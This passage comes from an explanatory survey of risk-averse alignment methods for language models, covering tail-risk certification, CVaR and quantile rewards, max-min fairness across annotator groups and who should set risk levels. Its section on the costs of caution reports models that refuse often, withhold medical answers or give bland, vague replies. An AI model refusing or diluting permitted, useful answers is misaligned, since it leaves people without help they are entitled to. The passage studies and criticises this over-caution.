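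*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the tail risk of the responses that users see, leaving the reward distribution alone. The method starts with a finished language model and an automatic harm score, such as the output of a toxicity classifier. People rate the harm of a sample of responses, and the method uses their ratings to choose how strictly to filter responses by the automatic score.

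Suppose developers want the average human harm rating over the worst 10% of cases to be at most 2. For each possible cut-off on the automatic score, the method uses a sample of human ratings to estimate that average and calculate a margin for sampling error. It then chooses a cut-off at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 2. The method applies to any risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles, which includes CVaR but not a variance penalty or entropic risk.

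The certificate means developers can be confident, at a chosen level such as 95%, that the tail risk of the filtered system is within the limit. If they repeated the whole procedure many times with new ratings, the limit would hold in about 95% or more of the repetitions. The certificate does not require the automatic score to agree with people. But if the score identifies harmful responses badly, the method has to filter more strictly, and may reject many harmless responses or find no acceptable cut-off.

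The guarantee covers the tail over all prompts together, so the system could still perform badly on one rare kind of question. It also relies on the human ratings to define harm, so it would not cover an error that the raters did not notice.

The method uses direct ratings, so it avoids the ambiguities of comparisons. But the certificate applies only to the language model, filter and range of prompts that produced the sample. If developers train the policy further, they need new ratings to certify it again. Reusing the old sample to choose among many candidate policies would also weaken the guarantee, because the policy that looks safest on that sample may do so partly by chance.

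## Choosing how risk-averse the training should be

Even when developers can trust their estimate of the lower tail, they have to decide how much weight to give it. In the certification example, they wanted the average harm over the worst 10% of cases to be at most 2. They had to choose both numbers themselves, because no theorem determines them. Training on a pessimistic score requires a similar choice of τ, α, λ or k.

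### How published methods set the level

The simplest way to set the level of risk aversion is to pick a round number. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile to compare safe and harmful responses, while Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the 10th percentile on the same pairs. The choice matters little if the conclusion holds at every reasonable level, so the best way to defend it is to repeat the experiment at several other levels.

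Researchers can also tune the level on a benchmark, as they often do with λ. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be making up for badly calibrated variances. If an ensemble reports a quarter of the true variance, tuning would produce a λ four times as large as a calibrated ensemble needs. That value may work well, but it suits only that ensemble, so another team should not copy it. Tuning on a benchmark that measures only harm will favour too much caution.

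Hahami and colleagues' default, λ = 1/(2β), needs no tuning and adjusts correctly to the scale of the rewards. If developers double every reward, they must also double β to keep the same policy, and the formula then halves λ, as it should. But developers choose β mainly for other reasons. Coste and colleagues needed β = 0.2 for a single reward model, which would make λ 2.5, while 0.01 was enough for their ensemble, which would make λ 50. A lower β gives the policy more freedom, so it probably does find more errors, but nothing shows that it needs a penalty 20 times as strong. Hahami and colleagues' paper is theoretical and does not test the default.

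A fourth option is to let users decide after training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* argues that no single α is likely to suit every application and user. It recommends a small α for medical or legal advice and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing. The quantile-guided alignment of Wang and colleagues also leaves the targets to users. Letting users choose is reasonable when they understand the setting and bear the consequences. But few users could say what changing α from 0.2 to 0.3 would do, and a harmful answer may hurt someone other than the user.

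Research on a different kind of risk aversion shows the value of stating a target level. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to be cautious with money and other resources under their own control. They chose an exponential utility with k = 0.01 per dollar. An agent with this utility values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it should take a sure $40 over the flip but choose the flip over a sure $37. It should also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

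These are choices between gambles rather than rewards for text, but stating a target level of risk aversion lets researchers test whether a model is too cautious as well as whether it is not cautious enough. One test used gambles that, under the target, were only slightly better to accept than to reject. A model based on Gemma-4-31B was too cautious on every one.

### What one level means for different distributions

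A CVaR level of 0.1 always refers to the worst tenth of a distribution, but the contents of that tenth and the justification for giving it extra weight depend on what the distribution is over.

| What varies | The worst tenth | What could justify the extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| People | Those who like the response least | A view about fairness between people |
| Reward models | The plausible models that score the response lowest | Higher true quality after training |
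| Sampled responses | The policy's lowest-scoring responses to a prompt | The severity of bad responses, or an aversion to risk itself |

Even a developer who cares only about average true quality should lower uncertain scores, because training selects responses that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example, any λ above 0.0625 makes the policy prefer the clear answer, which has a reliable score of 6, to the overrated page of citations.

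Suppose that on another prompt an unusual but excellent answer scores 9 with a variance of 36, and the alternative is again a reliable 6. Any λ above about 0.083 makes the policy prefer the reliable answer. The best λ therefore lies between the two values. Developers could look for it by training policies with different values of λ and asking people to rate the responses, without taking a position on the ethics of risk.

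Ratings cannot determine how much weight to give a dissatisfied minority. They might show that a change would help 95% of people slightly and harm 5% badly, but whether the change is worth making depends on how one weighs the benefit against the harm. More ratings would only make the two percentages more precise.

For sampled responses, the right degree of risk aversion depends largely on whether bad outcomes average out. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would decline it once but accept a hundred such bets. The chance of losing money overall falls from 50% for one bet to about 7% for a hundred.

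A chatbot's developer is in a similar position. If failures in millions of conversations are independent, the total harm will be close to the average harm times the number of conversations, so the average captures most of what matters to the developer. But the user who receives the dangerous dose does not benefit from the good answers other users get. Reward-model errors differ from independent sampling failures because the same errors can affect every conversation with the trained policy. They do not average out over more conversations, so the developer has a stronger reason to be cautious about them.

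### Does severity belong in the reward?

Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent assigns each outcome a utility and maximises the average. On this view, an outcome's utility should already reflect how bad it is, so adding a penalty for risk counts that badness twice.

In the painkiller example, a correct dose had a reward of 8 and a dangerous one had a reward of 0. If the difference should really be 100 times as large, the reward for a dangerous dose should be −792. If 2% of answers are dangerous, the average reward is then −8 instead of 7.84, and ordinary RLHF strongly discourages dangerous answers. Exponential utility can also correct a rating scale that understates how bad the worst outcomes are, and a defender of expected utility need not object to that use.

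However, developers rarely have rewards that measure severity, since preference comparisons hardly distinguish a moderate harm from a disastrous one. A risk measure can only crudely make up for this missing information, because it penalises a low reward for a dull joke as much as an equally low reward for recommending a dangerous dose. Asking annotators how serious each failure is would address the problem more directly.

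The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the claim that severity is all that matters. Her risk-weighted expected utility theory permits extra weight on bad outcomes even when the utilities already reflect how bad they are. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

u_low + w(p) · (u_high − u_low),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and w is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If w(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse. The earlier response B earned 8 with probability 0.9 and −4 otherwise, so its value falls from 6.8 to −4 + 0.81 × 12 = 5.72, below the guaranteed 6 of response A. CVaR fits the same formula, with a w that stays at zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to one. For α = 0.2, w(0.9) is 0.5 and B's value is 2, as before.

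Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the dispute with a problem that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices can't maximize expected utility, whatever utilities people assign to the amounts of money. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires 11% of the utility of $1 million to exceed 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the second requires the opposite.

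Buchak's formula allows both. Let w(p) = p², and let $5 million be worth twice as much as $1 million. The certain million then has a value of 1, against 0.990 for the gamble. In the second pair, the chance of $5 million has a value of 0.020, against 0.012 for the chance of $1 million.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that these common choices are mistakes. They also argue that its axioms are requirements of rationality and that agents who maximize expected utility do better in the long run. Even if Buchak is right, her theory only permits risk aversion and does not determine which w or α a developer should choose.

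### The average person or the worst-off

When the distribution ranges over people, one person may gain the reward that another loses. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for maximising average utility in such cases. In the first, an impartial person who imagines having an equal chance of being anyone affected, and who follows expected utility theory, will choose the option with the highest average utility. The second is a theorem that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if every individual and society as a whole satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is.

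People who give priority to the worst-off deny that weighing one person's interests against another's is like gambling. Someone who takes a risk and loses still had a chance of winning, but a minority that a chatbot serves badly gains nothing from the majority's better answers.

The extreme version of priority is the max-min rule, which considers only the lowest reward. Suppose policy P gives 95% of people a reward of 8 and the rest a reward of 3, while policy Q gives the same two groups 4 and 3.1. P has an average of 7.75 and Q about 3.96, so Harsanyi's rule selects P. The max-min rule selects Q because the worst-off get 0.1 more. CVaR across people is a compromise that selects P unless α is below about 0.051. Another compromise gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off, but not so much that the smallest such gain outweighs everything else.

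Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the max-min rule to groups of people. Their policy maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is the reward model for group u. Nobody has to label the groups in advance, but the data must show which comparisons came from the same person. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. During policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward at each round and runs a PPO update on that group's reward.

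They first showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy rose to 72% for the first group and fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

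They then trained policies from Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for three pairs of groups. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won against the original model. GPT-4 judged the comparisons by each group's preferences.

| Training | Pair 1, group A | Pair 1, group B | Pair 2, group A | Pair 2, group B | Pair 3, group A | Pair 3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
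| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, group A ten times as large | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Max-min training beat the single reward model trained on unbalanced data by 10 to 15 points for group B, without worsening group A's results. But the max-min reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained on balanced data (middle row). Max-min training beat that model by only 2 to 8 points for group B. Balancing the data accounts for the rest of the gain, about 7 or 8 points in each pair. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the responses.

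The missing zero point is also a problem for the max-min rule, which has to compare reward levels between groups to find the worst-off one. Developers could instead measure each group's improvement over the reference policy, but that would ignore how badly the reference policy served each group.

The number of groups also matters, because a small minority gets no protection if the method merges it into a larger group. If the method separates them, a group of ten people counts as much as a group of ten thousand. *MaxMin-RLHF* also averages each group's reward over all prompts, so a group could still fare badly on one kind of question. *MPO* (2025) presents both max-min training and an approach that maximises a weighted average of several rewards. Weights let developers give a minority extra influence without absolute priority, but developers have to choose them.

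### How a low quantile gives one objector a veto

A quantile taken over individual annotators' ratings can give a single person as much power as the max-min rule does. With N equally weighted annotators, the τ-quantile is the kth-lowest rating, where k is τN rounded up to a whole number. For τ = 0.01 and 100 annotators, this is the lowest rating, so a response that 99 people rate 8 and one person rates 0 scores 0. With 1,000 annotators and the same τ, ten people would have to rate the response 0 for it to score 0.

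Other risk measures limit the effect of one objector among 100, as the same ratings show.

| Score | All 100 rate it 8 | One rates it 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 7.92 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | 8 | 7.89 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 8 | 7.20 |
| Entropic risk, k = 1 | 8 | 4.57 |
| 0.01-quantile | 8 | 0 |

Giving people a veto encourages them to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues noted that annotators may have a reason to misreport under Borda count, and misreporting is simpler under a low quantile. Suppose 99 people rate response Y 9 and response X 5, while one person would honestly rate Y 6 and X 7. With honest ratings, the 0.01-quantile is 6 for Y and 5 for X, so Y wins. If the dissenter rates Y 0 instead, X wins. Under the mean, the same lie would lower Y's score by only 0.06, and Y would still win easily.

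Every other rater can do the same. If Y's supporters respond by rating X 0, both responses score 0 and the quantile no longer distinguishes them. A refusal can also be vetoed, because someone may consider it useless and rate it 0. Honest disagreement can have the same result, since for almost any answer, a large enough panel will contain someone who strongly dislikes it.

In practice, no annotator has quite this much control over a learned reward model, because only a few people usually judge each response and the model generalises from many responses. But a group that consistently objected to one kind of answer could still create a low tail for all answers of that kind.

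A higher τ would reduce the influence of a lone saboteur, but also that of a lone expert. If one of 100 annotators gives a medical answer 0, that person may be the only pharmacist on the panel and the only one to notice a wrong dose. Developers can check that objection, and if it is correct, the response deserves a low reward however many people liked it. Asking annotators to explain very low ratings would help separate factual objections from dislike, which no choice of τ can do.

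### What too much caution costs

An over-cautious policy might refuse harmless requests, give bland answers or avoid useful answers that some people dislike. There is more evidence about refusals than about the other two problems, and most of it is indirect.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested how language models choose between gambles and sure payoffs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens the same as a sure 7.6 tokens, although the gamble is worth 10 on average. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. Most of the recent models were close to risk-neutral, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 was even more so and refused very often. They suggest that leading models may be moving towards two extremes, stubborn neutrality and excessive refusal.

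Mikaelson and colleagues do not connect Opus 5.5's refusals to any training method, so the refusals are not evidence against lower-tail training in particular. They also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict behaviour in more realistic tasks. The experiment by Dhoot and colleagues comes closer to showing a side effect, because they trained the models to be risk-averse themselves. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which the training did not target.

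In medicine, refusing to answer can cause harm. *Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health advice, calls such answers unethical and dangerous. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and is told only to see a doctor may take both anyway. Whether a pessimistic score discourages refusals depends on how they are rewarded. If every refusal gets a guaranteed reward of 5, a risk-averse policy will treat refusing as a safe option. But if the reward reflects what happens to people who get no answer, some refusals will get low rewards, and a pessimistic score will count those against refusing.

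The loss of variety is easiest to see in creative writing. Suppose a policy can write four kinds of poem. Each of the first three gets 9 from a different third of readers and 4 from everyone else, while the fourth is bland and gets 5 from everyone. The first three average 5.67, so training on the mean would choose among them. Their 0.2-quantile is 4, so training on that quantile would produce the bland poem every time. A policy that asked readers what they like could give each of them a poem they rate 9. When people differ in taste, a penalty on disagreement therefore discards the information that would help most.

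*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* acknowledges that too much caution can reduce helpfulness or diversity, but its safety scores do not measure this loss.

People can also give useful answers low ratings for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose 97 of 100 people rate accurate information about emergency contraception 8, and three object to the subject and rate it 0. A vague answer gets 3 from everyone. The vague answer scores higher at the 0.01-quantile, 3 against 0, although the accurate one has an average of 7.76. The Pell Grant information from the college-aid example could be rejected in the same way, so a rule meant to protect minorities can withhold information that a minority needs.

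Zou and colleagues found that a risk-averse choice among existing responses raised the average human rating, so caution does not always reduce average quality. To find the point at which more caution makes responses worse, researchers could train policies at several levels of risk aversion and compare their severe failures, refusals of harmless requests, variety on creative prompts and ratings from the people each answer is for.

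### Who should decide

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss AI agents that act on a person's behalf, but much of their argument also applies to chatbots. They borrow three views of how an agent's attitude to risk should be chosen from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. On the deferential view, the agent should adopt the user's attitude. On the required view, some outside standard determines the attitude. On the permissive view, any reasonable attitude is allowed, including the developer's own.

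The choice between these views depends partly on why risk attitudes matter to people. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. The client has lost nothing if caution was only a strategy for getting money. But if the client also cares about not being exposed to such risks, they would object to the gamble whatever the result, and this interpretation favours deference.

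Deferring to users' attitudes to risk would require many different settings. In one set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and between 6% and 15% sought risk. Individual attitudes are also hard to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that choices between hypothetical lotteries are unreliable, and that people's general descriptions of their own attitudes are more reliable but less precise. Offering a few risk profiles may therefore be more realistic than setting a precise α for each user. *Position* objects to another form of personalisation, because it would mean giving AI companies details of people's mental health, finances or criminal records.

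When a person's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak proposes choosing for them as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. In her example, a driver finds that the back seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious also has grounds for complaint. Assuming that losses matter more is already risk-averse, so the principle cannot provide a neutral default.

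A user's risk settings can affect third parties who have no say in them, which limits how far developers should defer to the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that speeds because its passenger hates being late. The passenger's attitude to lateness does not justify the danger to pedestrians. Likewise, a user might reasonably accept riskier investment ideas from a chatbot, but should not be able to relax its caution about instructions that could injure other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers, who share responsibility for what their systems do, should limit the risk attitudes users can choose.

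These decisions could be divided according to the three kinds of distribution. Developers are best placed to set the penalty for reward-model error, because they can test it and users cannot. Users have the strongest claim to decide how much risk to accept in answers that affect only them. It is harder to say who should decide how much weight to give a dissatisfied minority, since a developer has no special authority to do so and a vote among users would favour the majority. At the least, the people who would be worse off should have a say.

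None of them can judge a setting without knowing its effects. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose that developers publish a track record for each risk profile, much as US retirement plans must report the past returns of the investments they offer. For a travel assistant, the record might include the percentage of flights missed and the average wait in airports. A developer that trains on lower-tail rewards could report the tail level, what the distribution ranges over, and the rates of severe failures and needless refusals. Meta explained how it combined safety and helpfulness scores for Llama 2, but that rule does not use the lower tail of a distribution.
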